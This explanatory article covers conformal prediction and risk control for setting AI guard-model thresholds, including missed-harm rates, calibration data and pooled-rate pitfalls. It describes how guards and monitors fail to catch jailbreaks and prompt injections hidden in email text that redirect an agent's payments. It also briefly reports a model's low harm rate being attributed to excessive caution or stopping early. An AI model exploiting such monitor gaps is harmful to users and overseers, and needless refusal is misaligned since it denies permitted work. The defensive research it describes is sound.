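# Conformal prediction and risk control for setting content safety thresholds

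## Guard models, thresholds and the idea of a statistical guarantee

Conformal prediction and risk control are statistical methods for choosing a cut-off on a model's output so that an error rate stays below a stated limit. In content safety, the model is a guard model, which scores prompts or responses for harmful content, and the cut-off determines which ones an AI product blocks. Developers have mostly chosen the cut-off by trying values on a labelled sample and keeping one that performed well. Conformal methods also start from labelled examples, but they come with a proof that the error rate on new traffic will stay within the limit, provided that the new traffic resembles the examples in a precise sense. Most of the practical difficulty comes from this condition. The proof holds regardless of how accurate the guard model is or how its scores are distributed.

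### From harm score to decision

A guard model screens the prompts or answers of a separate model that chats or completes tasks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis describes the usual layout in *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison made in partnership with NVIDIA. An input guard screens the user's prompt before the main model answers, and an output guard screens the answer before the user sees it. Some products run only one of the two.

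Many guards are language models trained to write a one-word verdict, "safe" or "unsafe". The verdict alone gives users no threshold to adjust, so they compute a score from the model's internals. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method, which is to take the raw outputs (logits) *z* that the model assigns to the two verdict words and convert them into probabilities that sum to one.

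$$\text{harm score} = \frac{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}}}{e^{z_{\text{unsafe}}} + e^{z_{\text{safe}}}}$$

Logits of 2 for "unsafe" and 0 for "safe" give a harm score of 0.88. Other guards produce scores directly. Iris Content Guard, which the company Reflection released in November 2026, returns 14 scores between 0 and 1, one for each category of harm. By default, it flags an item when any score reaches 0.5.

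A higher harm score means that the content is more likely to be harmful. The system flags any item that scores at or above the threshold, λ. The missed-harm rate is the share of harmful items that the system does not flag, and the false-refusal rate is the share of benign items that it does flag. Some papers score safety instead, so a low score indicates likely harm. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) does this and uses the terms missed detections and false alarms. Subtracting a safety probability from 1 turns it into a harm score.

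Raising λ lowers the false-refusal rate but raises the missed-harm rate. How much harm is missed at a given false-refusal rate depends on the guard. In *Iris Content Guard*, Ovalle, Proud and colleagues (2026) set each guard's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of safe items on their own benchmark. At that limit, Iris missed 21.4% of harmful requests and 6.8% of harmful responses. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a general-purpose model prompted to act as a guard, missed more than half of the harmful requests, even though its F1 score on requests (a common summary of accuracy) was almost the same as Iris's, at 88.5% against 88.8%. Its scores clustered near 0 and 1, so a threshold high enough to stay within the 5% limit also let many harmful requests through.

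Suppose a company runs a chatbot behind a guard model. Its reviewers have labelled 500 conversations as harmful and 2,000 as benign, and the guard has given each conversation a harm score. None of these 2,500 conversations were used to train the guard. They are the company's calibration set, the labelled examples from which it will compute the threshold. The company will accept missing up to 5% of harmful conversations, and this limit is its target rate, α.

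### Why a tuned threshold is only an estimate

The obvious procedure is to sort the 500 harmful scores and place λ so that 25 fall below it. The system then misses 5% of the sample, and the company reports a missed-harm rate of 5%.

That figure is a point estimate, measured on one sample with no indication of how far off it may be. If the true rate at some fixed threshold is 5%, a sample of 500 will commonly show anything from about 3% to 7%. Choosing the threshold on the same sample adds a small bias, because the company picks the value that only just meets the limit. When no two scores are equal, a threshold chosen this way has a true missed-harm rate above 5% in about 55% of the samples the company might have collected. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)* (2016), a paper on classifiers that must keep one kind of error below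 a limit, reports the same failure in simulations, where holding the error to α on the sample does not reliably hold it to α in the population.

The published figures for Iris are estimates of this sort, because its developers chose the threshold on the same benchmark they used to measure detection. Ovalle and colleagues advise users to treat 0.5 as a starting point and to choose a threshold using a labelled sample of their own conversations.

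With a smaller sample, the realized rate can differ more from its target by chance. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) studied jailbreak detectors, which look for prompts written to get around a model's safety training. They set thresholds for a 5% false-refusal rate on 200 benign prompts from a curated dataset, and calculated that chance alone could raise the realized rate to about 9%. On benign prompts from real users, one detector's rate was between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model it was protecting. Those rates are too high to be explained by chance. The real prompts scored higher than the curated ones, and no correction for sample size can fix that.

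All this might be avoidable if the scores were reliable probabilities, but guard models have a poor record of calibration. A classifier is well calibrated, in the older sense of the word, if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right. Liu and colleagues tested nine guard models on 12 public datasets and found that they tended to be overconfident, with many making most of their predictions with over 90% confidence. The lowest average gap between confidence and accuracy for any model was 14.4 percentage points on prompts and 11.4 on responses.

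But even perfect calibration would not bound the missed-harm rate. For example, a guard might score 10,000 conversations, giving 100 of them a score of 0.9, of which 90 are harmful, and the other 9,900 a score of 0.02, of which 198 are harmful. Both scores exactly match the proportion of harmful conversations, yet a threshold of 0.5 misses 198 of the 288 harmful ones, or 69%. The missed-harm rate depends on how scores are distributed among the harmful conversations, and calibration only fixes the proportion that are harmful at each score.

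In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) tested standard calibration methods on a related task, phishing detection. They had Claude Sonnet 4, by then an old model, score emails, aiming to flag at most 1% of legitimate mail. A threshold tuned on validation data flagged 4.0%. Temperature scaling (dividing the logits by one fitted constant) and isotonic regression (fitting a rising step function to the scores) did not change this figure. Neither method can reverse the order of two emails, and Claude had used only 11 distinct scores, so the boundary between flagged and unflagged mail did not move. A conformal threshold computed from 2,000 legitimate emails flagged 0.8% of legitimate mail, but the share of unwanted mail caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%.

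The result is slightly weaker evidence for conformal methods than it looks. The validation set held 1,705 legitimate emails, too many for chance to explain a fourfold overshoot. More likely, a large number of emails had the same score as the tuned threshold, in which case handling ties more carefully would have closed much of the gap without conformal methods.

### Exchangeability and the rank argument

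New traffic must resemble the calibration set in the sense of being exchangeable with it. Random quantities R₁, …, Rₙ₊₁ are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering.

For example, suppose three harmful conversations have scores of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.9. If we shuffle them, put two in the calibration set and treat the last as new, all six orders are equally likely, so the new conversation has a one-in-three chance of being the one that scored 0.2. Now suppose instead that the new conversation is always the most recent, and that users have lately learned a phrasing that gets low scores from the guard. The low score then tends to come last, so exchangeability fails.

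Exchangeability is a weaker condition than independence. Independent draws from one unchanging source are always exchangeable, but so are cards dealt from a shuffled deck, even though each card changes the odds for the next. The condition has to hold across conversations, not across the turns within one, a point that Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem (2026) expect people to misunderstand. In their example in *Conf-Guard*, a developer picks attackers at random from a fixed pool and asks each to try to break the model over a whole conversation. Each attacker will adapt from turn to turn, so the turns are not exchangeable, but the conversations are.

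The guarantee follows from counting ranks. Suppose the company sets λ at the 25th lowest of its 500 harmful scores. A new harmful conversation is missed only if its score is below λ, which would place it among the lowest 25 of the 501 scores, old and new together. If the 501 conversations are exchangeable, the new one is equally likely to take any rank, so the chance of a miss is at most 25/501, or just under 5%.

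The tuned threshold was the 26th lowest score, with 25 old scores below it, so the same count gives a miss probability of 26/501, or 5.2%. With 500 examples, the correction moves the threshold by one rank. It matters more with 30 examples. Tuning would allow one miss in the sample, giving a 6.5% chance of missing a new item, while the conformal rule allows none and reduces that chance to 3.2%.

The same counting works from the top of the scale, and a limit on false refusals would apply it to the 2,000 benign scores. *Towards Computational Provenance* (2026), on detecting hidden signals in generated text, has an extreme case in which the detector's threshold is the largest of 512 scores recorded with no signal present. A new signal-free example therefore exceeds the threshold with probability at most 1/513. Rank tests in classical statistics have long used the same reasoning, and *Exchangeability,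 Conformal Prediction, and Rank Tests* (2020) explains the connection in detail.

The argument requires the guard to be fixed before anyone computes the threshold. If the company had trained it on the 500 harmful conversations, they would probably score higher than a new conversation, which would then no longer be equally likely to take any rank. Tied scores don't weaken the guarantee for harmful content, because a new item that ties with λ gets flagged. But a benign item that ties with λ is falsely refused, so a threshold meant to limit false refusals has to be above the tied scores. This can greatly reduce detection. When Bista and colleagues used GPT-4o, which returned ten distinct scores, the conformal threshold cut the share of unwanted mail caught from 88.7% to 56.4%, and they judged the result unfit for deployment.

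The counting argument does not depend on the guard's quality. A guard that scored at random would get the same bound on missed harm, but it would flag about 95% of benign conversations. The theorem limits only missed harm, and the number of false alarms depends on how well the guard separates harmful from benign conversations. Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, make a similar point about warning systems for drivers and robots, where an alarm that always sounds misses no danger but is useless.

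### Average and high-confidence guarantees

The rank argument gives an average guarantee, meaning that the error rate is at most α when averaged over all the calibration sets the company might have drawn. The set it did draw may have produced a threshold with a higher error rate. Under a high-confidence guarantee, the error rate is at most α for all but a fraction δ of the possible calibration sets. The company also chooses δ, which is called the failure probability.

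Bista and colleagues calibrated a fine-tuned classifier on only 100 legitimate emails, again with a 1% limit on the false-positive rate. Over repeated draws the rate averaged 0.6%, but its standard deviation was also 0.6 percentage points, so some draws exceeded the limit.

An average guarantee needs far fewer examples than a high-confidence one. Luo and colleagues ask whether 30 recorded dangerous situations can support a 5% limit on missed warnings. By the count above, 30 is enough for an average guarantee but too few for a high-confidence one, because a system with a true miss rate of 5% would still catch all 30 about 21% of the time.

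Luo and colleagues think the weaker guarantee suits an individual driver, who will rarely meet more than one such emergency, better than a company with a large fleet, where failures may occur together. A chatbot operator looks more like the fleet company because it computes one threshold from one calibration set and applies it to every conversation. An unlucky calibration sample therefore affects all of them until someone recalibrates.

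### Where the methods came from

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed conformal prediction starting in the late 1990s. Originally, it had a classifier return a set of labels instead of a single one, with a guarantee that the set would contain the right label at a chosen rate. Split conformal prediction, the version in general use today, dates from 2002 and uses a separate calibration set, as the company in the example does.

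Work in the early 2020s extended the idea from label sets to other kinds of error. Risk-controlling prediction sets, which Stephen Bates and colleagues published in 2021, gave high-confidence guarantees for error measures that only fall as the sets grow. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), first circulated in 2021 and published in a journal in 2025, also handles errors that rise and fall as the threshold moves, because it treats each candidate threshold as a hypothesis to test. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022), which appeared at ICLR in 2024, returned to the average guarantee and extended it to any bounded loss that moves in one direction with the threshold.

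Luo and colleagues had already used a conformal threshold in robotics to limit missed dangers. Work on text classifiers came later, with *Reliably Bounding False Positives* (2025) limiting how often a detector mistakes human writing for a machine's. During 2026, several groups turned to safety systems for language models. *CORA* (2026) uses conformal risk control to limit how often agents that operate a phone carry out harmful actions. Schirmer and colleagues calibrated alarms that monitor a model's output as it appears, with either kind of guarantee, and Zhang and colleagues used a conformal threshold to decide when to cut off a conversation that is turning into a jailbreak.

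## Choosing which error rate to bound

A target such as "less than 1% harm" can refer to several quantities, and conformal methods will bound whichever one the user chooses. This choice can matter more than the statistics that follow, because a guard can meet a 1% limit on one quantity while letting every harmful item through.

### Three rates that are easy to confuse

Let S be an item's harm score, so that the system releases the item if S is below λ. A limit on harm could then apply to any of these:

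$$\text{missed-harm rate} = P(S < \lambda \mid \text{harmful})$$

$$\text{joint rate} = P(\text{harmful and } S < \lambda)$$

$$\text{harm among released items} = P(\text{harmful} \mid S < \lambda)$$

Three error rates count the harmful items that the system releases. The missed-harm rate divides that count by all harmful items, the joint rate by all traffic, and the rate of harm among released items by all released items. The joint rate equals the missed-harm rate times the share of traffic that is harmful. Dividing the joint rate by the share of traffic that the system releases gives the rate of harm among released items.

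Suppose a chatbot handles a million conversations, of which 5,000 (0.5%) are harmful. Three possible guards would have these rates:

| Guard | Missed-harm rate | Joint rate | Harm among released items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks nothing | 100% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Misses 5% of harmful and flags 10% of benign conversations | 5% | 0.025% | 0.028% |
| Flags 95% of all conversations at random | 5% | 0.025% | 0.5% |

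Less than 1% of the unfiltered traffic was harmful, so the guard that blocks nothing satisfies a 1% limit on both the joint rate and the rate of harm among released items. The random guard has the same missed-harm and joint rates as the useful one, but the conversations it releases are no safer than unfiltered traffic.

An operator can use the joint rate to estimate how many harmful conversations the guard will miss per million. But the rate depends on how often users attempt harm, which the operator does not control. If a new jailbreak spreads and harmful traffic rises from 0.5% to 5%, the joint rate rises tenfold even if the guard catches the same share of attempts.

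The joint rate also depends on the mix of examples in the calibration set. The company's set is 20% harmful, presumably because reviewers went looking for harm. If the company ran conformal risk control on all 2,500 conversations with a 5% limit on the joint rate, the procedure would accept a threshold that missed 124 of the 500 harmful ones, about 25%. The guarantee would apply to traffic that is also 20% harmful, which the company does not have.

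A valid bound on the joint rate requires a random sample of real traffic, and the sample has to be large when harm is rare. If 0.5% of conversations are harmful and the company wants to miss at most 5% of those, it would need a joint limit of 0.025%. The smallest limit that n examples can support is 1/(n + 1), so the company would have to label 3,999 random conversations, about 20 of them harmful. It could reach the same 5% limit with 19 labeled conversations if it calibrated on harmful ones alone.

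The share of released items that are harmful is harder to control. Raising the threshold λ releases more harmful items but also more benign ones, so the share can rise or fall. Conformal risk control requires an error that moves in only one direction as λ increases, so bounding this share needs a method without that restriction, such as Learn then Test.

The same confusion can arise with false refusals. If 0.5% of conversations are harmful, and a guard flags 95% of those and 1% of benign ones, about 68% of the conversations it flags will be benign.

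### CORA and the executed-harm rate

*CORA*, the system for agents that operate a phone, bounds a joint rate. Before the agent taps, types or swipes, a model called the Guardian gives the proposed action a risk score s. The system carries out the action if s is at or below a threshold τ. Otherwise a second model, the Diagnostician, chooses whether to ask the user for confirmation, have the agent reconsider or abort. The loss for each action is

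$$L(\tau) = \ell \cdot \mathbf{1}\{s \le \tau\}$$

where ℓ is 1 if carrying out the action would be harmful and 0 if not, and the second factor is 1 if the system carries it out. Calibration on n labelled actions selects the largest τ for which

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(\tau) + 1\right) \le \alpha$$

The average of L is the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and executed. But the paper describes α = 0.01 as ensuring that "no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful", which is a limit on the share of executed actions that are harmful. If the Guardian let through only half of the proposed actions, an average L of 1% would mean that 2% of the executed actions were harmful.

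*CORA* introduces Phone-Harm, a benchmark of 150 harmful and 150 benign phone tasks, and tests its system on it. On the harmful tasks, the harm rate per step was 4.37% with CORA. Without a safeguard, it was 3.58% for the phone agent AutoGLM and 0.40% for GPT-5. An agent without a safeguard could therefore have met a 5% limit on harm per step, even on tasks chosen to be dangerous.

CORA's advantage was on whole tasks. It handled 79.8% of the harmful tasks correctly, compared with 44.4% for AutoGLM and 37.5% for GPT-5. The team attributes GPT-5's low harm rate to excessive caution or stopping early. CORA intervened unnecessarily at a rate of 19.2% on harmful tasks and 0.4% on benign ones. The team used a language model to judge which steps were harmful, after comparing its judgments with human labels.

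On MobileRisk, a public benchmark, CORA missed 23.5% of unsafe cases and flagged 53.9% of safe ones. A limit on the joint rate constrains neither error rate. An operator who wants to know how many attacks will succeed needs a bound on the missed-harm rate instead.

### Who decides what counts as harm

Each of these rates also depends on someone's definition of "harmful". In the running example, the company's reviewers apply its content policy, so a certificate covers harm as they label it, even where those labels are mistaken. In some systems, a model assigns the labels instead.

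Kang, Chen and Li (2026), in *C-SafeGen*, define the risk of a response y to a prompt x as

$$R_G(x, y) = 1 - G(\text{safe} \mid x, y)$$

where the last term is the probability, according to a guard model G, that the response is safe. If the guard is 98% sure that a response is safe, its risk is 0.02, even if every human reader would call it dangerous.

The guard also checks the text so far each time the language model completes a claim, which is roughly a sentence. If the risk is too high, the system deletes the claim and samples another. The strictness of this check is one of several settings that make up a configuration.

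Theorem 1 in Kang and colleagues' paper uses a set of calibration prompts to compute a ceiling on the risk of one fixed configuration, with a failure probability of δ. The proof bounds the average risk, although the theorem's wording seems to cover each individual output. It uses the Hoeffding and Bentkus inequalities, which limit how far a sample average is likely to fall from the true one. For example, an average risk of 5% over 500 prompts gives a ceiling of about 7.5% when δ is 5%. In Theorem 2, the user sets an acceptable level of risk, called the nominal risk, and the procedure tests many configurations against it. The procedure divides δ among the tests so that the chance of approving even one configuration that exceeds the nominal risk is at most δ.

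The experiments used harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, with added strings optimized to break the model's refusals. The tested models were Llama models with 8 and 13 billion parameters, and the guards were LlamaGuard3-8B and ShieldGemma-9B. The measured risk stayed under the Theorem 1 ceiling for all the generation methods compared, and claim-by-claim checking had the lowest risk. With a nominal risk of 0.10, every configuration tested stayed below the limit. Checking claims took about 7 seconds per response, while writing ten responses and keeping the safest took more than 40 seconds.

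These results support the statistics, but they do not establish how many responses were harmful, because the tests also used a guard's own probabilities to measure risk. Resampling makes this worse. The system generates new responses until the guard classifies one as safe, so the harmful responses most likely to get through are those the guard misclassifies. If the guard's average unsafe probability were 5% while human reviewers judged 15% of responses harmful, a certificate bounding risk at 10% would hold for the guard's probabilities but understate the harm that reviewers found. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the certificate depends heavily on the classifier's quality and coverage.

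A developer can avoid the problem by having people label the calibration responses. The guard's score then decides only what to block.

### How a pooled rate hides a rare category

Even with trustworthy labels, one overall error rate averages across different kinds of harm. Suppose 25 of the company's 500 harmful conversations are about self-harm. A threshold at the 25th lowest harmful score misses 24 conversations in the sample. All 24 could be among the 25 about self-harm, and the guarantee on the overall rate would still hold. A limit of α on the overall rate allows an error rate of up to α/p in a category that makes up a share p of the items.

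*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for agents that call software tools. An agent paying an invoice fills in fields such as an account and an amount, and hidden text in an email might redirect the payment. Outside text can legitimately influence the body of an email, but it should never choose a recipient or a password. The paper therefore gives every field a role, such as target (a recipient or account), credential, command or content. A violation occurs when untrusted text changes a field against the user's intent and the system lets the change through. Target fields made up about 12% of the fields in the paper's data, so a 1% limit on violations across all fields would permit violations in about 8% of target fields.

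They also prove that a controller cannot do better using pooled losses alone. Two settings can have identical scores and equally many violations, even though attackers alter only content fields in one and only target fields in the other. A controller given only the scores and the pooled loss will behave the same way in both. To guarantee a rate of α for target fields, it must therefore keep the pooled rate at or below α times their share of all fields, even where attackers never alter a target field. For a 1% limit, the pooled rate must be at most 0.12%.

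On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks hidden in the text that agents read, a pooled controller with a 10% limit had an overall violation rate of 2.9% but let through every attacked target field. Rahman and colleagues tried several ways of weighting the pooled loss towards risky fields, calibrated to a 1% limit on target violations. Every weighting either exceeded the limit, in one case reaching 21.2%, or reduced the agent's task success to almost nothing on at least one model.

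A similar gap appears in access control, where software decides which requests for data to grant. *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control* (Sarghaleh and Hazrati, 2026) used a conformal threshold to limit the share of unsafe requests that a learned model grants. In a synthetic test, about 125 of 2,908 unsafe requests belonged to a group that no fixed rule blocked. With a 5% limit, the system granted 4.7% of unsafe requests overall but 39% of those in the rare group. With a 0.5% limit, it granted 0.46% overall and 5.9% in the rare group, but it refused 20.1% of legitimate requests, up from 4.4%.

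Sarghaleh and Hazrati wrote the synthetic policy themselves and do not present it as evidence about real ones. They also tested a strict pooled limit on two real policies, where holding unsafe grants to 1% meant withholding 70% of legitimate grants under one policy and 22% under the other. Tightening a pooled limit until it protects a rare group can therefore mean withholding a large share of legitimate grants.

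### Calibrating each group separately

The more direct remedy is to compute a threshold for each group from that group's examples alone, so that the guarantee holds within the group. When Rahman and colleagues did this with a 1% limit, violations in target fields averaged between 0.0% and 0.3% across six models. They also tested thresholds after changing the attacks or the model without recalibrating. In this test, choosing the right rate to bound mattered more than the conformal correction. Separate thresholds met a 2% limit in every condition, with or without the correction, while a pooled conformal threshold met it only 57.5% of the time.

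Each group needs enough data, because the minimum limit of 1/(n + 1) now applies to each group separately. The target role had between 145 and 531 calibration fields per model, enough for a 1% limit. The credential role never had more than 22, and some splits of the data had none. Combining all six models gave only about 91 credential fields, but a 1% limit with 95% confidence (δ = 5%) needs about 300. Rahman and colleagues merged credentials with the other high-risk roles and could certify the merged group at 1%. But that certificate is also pooled, so it does not show that the error rate for credentials is within 1%.

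Separate calibration also lowered the agents' success rate. In replays, the agents succeeded at 35.1% of recorded tasks with no defence. With role-specific thresholds, they succeeded at 9.9% when the system rejected flagged calls and 25.2% when it replaced suspicious values with trusted ones. These figures are rough because a recorded agent cannot change its plan after a block.

The rate that Rahman and colleagues certify is a joint rate within each role, because it counts violations among all fields, attacked or not. This made little difference in their benchmark, where 85% to 94% of target fields were attacked. In a product where attacks are rare, the system could meet the limit even if most attacks succeeded. Calibrating only on attacked fields bounds the share of attacks that succeed, however common attacks are.

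In content moderation, the category of harm in a conversation is not known in advance, whereas the type of a field, such as recipient or password, is. If the guard produces a single harm score, the company can compute a threshold for each category and apply the lowest one to all traffic. A conversation that scores below the lowest threshold also scores below the threshold for its own category, so the missed-harm rate stays within α in every category. A guard such as Iris, which scores each kind of harm separately, can have a separate threshold for each score.

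Both approaches increase false refusals, and small categories cause much of the increase. With 25 self-harm conversations, a 5% limit allows no misses, so the lowest-scoring conversation sets the category's threshold. If the company uses a single harm score, that conversation could determine the threshold for all traffic. A high-confidence guarantee with a δ of 5% would require at least 59 examples in the category.

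### Average harm and the worst cases

So far every item has been either harmful or benign. When harm comes in degrees, such as a toxicity rating from 0 to 1, the user also has to choose how to summarize the ratings. An average can conceal rare but severe outputs. Financial risk managers use two alternatives:

$$\text{VaR}_\beta = \inf\{x : F(x) \ge \beta\}$$

$$\text{CVaR}_\beta = \frac{1}{1-\beta}\int_\beta^1 \text{VaR}_p \, dp$$

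Value-at-risk (VaR) is the loss at a chosen percentile, and conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) is the average loss beyond that percentile. If 990 of 1,000 responses have a toxicity loss of 0.01 and the other ten have 0.9, the mean is 0.019, which looks harmless. VaR at the 99% level is only 0.01, because the bad responses begin just past that point. CVaR at the same level is 0.9.

In *Prompt Risk Control*, an early application to language models, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) chose among system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot. In one experiment, they compared 20 prompts on 3,500 user queries and required toxicity at the 92.5th percentile to be at most 0.05, with 95% confidence. The prompt with the best average helpfulness score broke this limit, so they chose the most helpful prompt that passed. The limit did not cap toxicity in the most toxic 7.5%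 of responses, and Zollo and colleagues warn that their guarantees do not cover each individual user. As in *C-SafeGen*, a classifier, here the toxicity model Detoxify, defined the harm.

*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) bounds CVaR, using human ratings to measure harm and a classifier to filter responses. For each calibration prompt, the language model generates several responses, which people rate for harm and the classifier scores. At each possible threshold, the loss for a prompt is the worst human rating among the responses that score below it. The procedure picks the highest threshold at which an upper confidence bound on the CVaR of these losses is within the limit. In use, the system samples responses until one scores below the threshold. The guarantee holds however much the classifier disagrees with people, but poor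 agreement means the system must sample more responses before it finds one that passes.

The main guarantee holds only asymptotically, as the calibration set grows. Chen and colleagues also give versions that are valid for any sample size, but these are more conservative. They tested all three versions on 10,000 prompts with Llama 2 7B, using 60% of the prompts for calibration. On the rest, CVaR stayed within the limit, and fewer samples were needed as the two sets of scores agreed more closely. However, Detoxify stood in for the human raters, and retrained copies of Detoxify served as the filter. Real raters might disagree with a classifier in ways that are harder for the method to handle.

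A follow-up by Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, presents a method that adjusts the threshold after each observed loss. The method makes no assumption about how the data arise, and after T rounds the CVaR of the losses is at most α + C/√T, for a constant C. The C/√T term shrinks more slowly than the 1/T typical of similar methods for average loss, because the cases that determine CVaR are rare.

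Scarce data is also the company's main obstacle. The worst 1% of its 500 harmful conversations is only five, too few for a useful bound on their average severity. The company could instead have reviewers mark the severe conversations, then apply a stricter limit on missed harm to that group. A 1% limit would need at least 99 severe examples for an average guarantee and 299 for a high-confidence one with a δ of 5%.

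## Collecting and labelling the calibration examples

The sample sizes given so far, such as 19 harmful conversations for a 5% limit, apply when the examples are correctly labelled and exchangeable with future traffic. A company can rarely prove either condition, but it can control how it collects the examples and when it uses them.

### Freezing the guard first

Bista and colleagues recommend training the guard, then validating it, then freezing it, and only then calibrating on data not used in the earlier steps. Freezing has to cover everything that affects a score, including the prompt if the guard is a general-purpose language model. In one test, they had GPT-4o score each email three times with some randomness and averaged the results. At a 1% limit on false positives, averaging caught 73.2% of unwanted mail, compared with 28.5% for a single randomized run. The averaging was part of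 the guard, so they fixed it before calibrating.

They advise collecting and scoring a fresh calibration set after any change to the model or prompt. Rescoring the old examples is safe only if those examples did not influence the change. If engineers rewrote the prompt after reading conversations in the old set that the guard had missed, that set has become tuning data.

The same rule forbids calibrating several guards on the same examples and keeping the one with the fewest false refusals, because that guard is more likely than the others to have a threshold that came out too high by luck. Repeating the calibration until the result looks good has the same effect. If the company calibrated on five separate batches of 500 harmful conversations with a 5% limit and kept the highest threshold, its missed-harm rate would average just over 6%. Lowering λ after calibration never raises the missed-harm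 rate.

The examples must also come from the same process as future traffic. Bista and colleagues calibrated a fine-tuned classifier on legitimate emails from the Enron collection and tested it on legitimate emails from SpamAssassin, another public collection. With a 1% limit, it flagged 2.1%, compared with 1.1% when both sets came from SpamAssassin. Claude Sonnet 4 stayed below 1% when calibrated on either collection and tested on the other. A simple text classifier could identify an email's source 97.7% of the time, so the sources differed, but the difference did not affect every guard's scores. A company could run a similar check by training a classifier to distinguish its calibration examples from recent traffic. If the classifier succeeds, the company can then compare the guard's scores on the two sets.

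### When a hundred prompts count as one

Red teams, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, often write one successful prompt and then produce many variations on it. A guard tends to give them similar scores, so a hundred variations provide little more information than one.

Suppose the company's 500 harmful conversations came from five jailbreak templates, with 100 paraphrases of each. With a 5% limit, λ is the 25th lowest score, which probably belongs to the template that is hardest for the guard to detect. If an attacker uses a sixth template from the same source, there is a one-in-six chance that it is harder to detect than the other five. The chance of a miss is therefore about 17%, well above the 5% limit that would hold if the 500 examples were independent.

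Whether this matters depends on what the company wants to certify. If future attackers will use the same five templates in the same proportions, then 500 randomly chosen conversations are a valid sample of their attacks. If the guarantee must cover new templates, the company needs a sample of templates, with at least 19 for a 5% limit.

The simplest remedy is to pick one conversation at random from each template and discard the rest. Conformal risk control can use every conversation if the template is treated as the unit. A template's loss is the share of its paraphrases that the guard misses, which lies between 0 and 1 and never falls as λ rises. With 50 templates and a 5% limit, the losses can total at most 1.55, so the guard could miss every paraphrase of one template and half the paraphrases of another. The guarantee then weights all templates equally, however many conversations each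 produced.

The same reasoning applies to authors and sources. If each member of a red team contributes 20 conversations in a personal style, the guarantee for a new attacker depends on the number of members rather than the number of conversations. When the company divides its data into training, tuning, calibration and test sets, it should keep all conversations from one template or author in the same set. Otherwise the guard may train on near-copies of the calibration examples and give those examples higher scores than new attacks. A test set containing near-copies of the calibration examples would make the threshold look better than it is.

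Removing exact duplicates only partly solves this. Bista and colleagues compared digital fingerprints of the email texts, then standardized the text and removed 16 more duplicates. Neither step would catch paraphrases. To find them, the company needs to record where each prompt came from or group prompts by meaning.

### Confirmed-benign conversations

Benign conversations are easy to find, but those a company has confirmed as benign are not a random sample. Bista and colleagues point out that in email security, legitimate messages get confirmed because a filter cleared them, an analyst reviewed them or a customer vouched for them. Each route selects a different kind of message.

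Automatically cleared conversations are the most dangerous calibration examples for a limit on false refusals. If a guard has been refusing 4% of benign conversations, and the company calibrates it only on conversations the guard released, the sample contains none of the benign conversations with the highest scores. A threshold that flags 1% of this sample would flag about 5% of all benign conversations. Analyst-reviewed conversations have the opposite bias. Analysts mostly see what the guard flagged, so the scores are unusually high, the threshold will be too high, and the system will miss more harm than necessary.

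Bista and colleagues suggest matching the calibration set to traffic on known features, such as the proportion of emails with full technical headers. They also mention weighting the examples. Weights can correct for unequal sampling if the company knows each conversation's chance of selection, but they can't make up for leaving out conversations that had no chance of being selected.

For benign traffic, the company can afford the better solution, which is to draw conversations at random before the guard acts on them and have people label them. If 0.5% of traffic is harmful, about 2,010 random conversations will contain 2,000 benign ones.

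### Harmful examples and blocked conversations

The same approach would require labelling about 100,000 random conversations to find 500 harmful ones. Companies therefore look for harm where they expect to find it, most conveniently among conversations the guard has already flagged. This can badly distort the result. Suppose the guard flags 80% of harmful conversations and reviewers look only at flagged ones. The 20% it didn't flag all have lower scores than anything in the sample, so a threshold that misses 5% of the harmful conversations in the reviewed set will miss 24% of all harmful conversations.

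User reports and random checks of unflagged traffic can find some of the missing cases, but most companies will still need red-team or synthetic examples, which give a narrower guarantee. Zhang and colleagues, for instance, built a benchmark in which a language model conducts the attacks. If a threshold is calibrated on these attacks, its guarantee covers further attacks by the same model under the same instructions. Human attackers may behave differently, and adding more synthetic conversations would not show by how much.

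Blocked conversations are also hard to label. Zhang and colleagues label each malicious conversation with the last turn before the model gives an unsafe response. If an earlier guard ended a conversation at the second turn, nobody knows whether the model would have given an unsafe response at the fourth. Dropping blocked conversations leaves mainly attacks that the earlier guard scored low, so the new threshold will probably be lower than necessary. This reduces missed harm but increases false refusals.

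Alternatively, the company can label the prompts. In a variant of *Conf-Guard* that decides before the model answers, the label marks the first malicious prompt, so reviewers don't need a response. The guarantee then covers malicious prompts that the guard lets through, including those the model would have refused anyway. The company can also generate the blocked response without showing it to the user, which reveals what the model would have said but not how the user would have replied. To observe complete attacks, it can have red-teamers work against a test version with the guard's blocking turned off.

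### How wrong labels move the threshold

Now suppose the company has collected its 500 conversations properly but mislabelled 15 benign ones as harmful, and the guard correctly scores all 15 near zero. With a 2% limit, the conformal rule permits 9 misses in the sample, so λ is the tenth lowest score, which belongs to one of the mislabelled conversations. The threshold therefore falls to the level of ordinary benign content. The system still meets the limit on missed harm, but the product is unusable because almost everything is flagged.

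The same errors have a much smaller effect with a 5% limit. The rule then permits 24 misses, of which 15 are mislabelled benign conversations and 9 are harmful. The system will miss about 2% of harmful conversations instead of 5%, but it will also make some extra false refusals. These errors matter most when their share of the sample exceeds the target rate.

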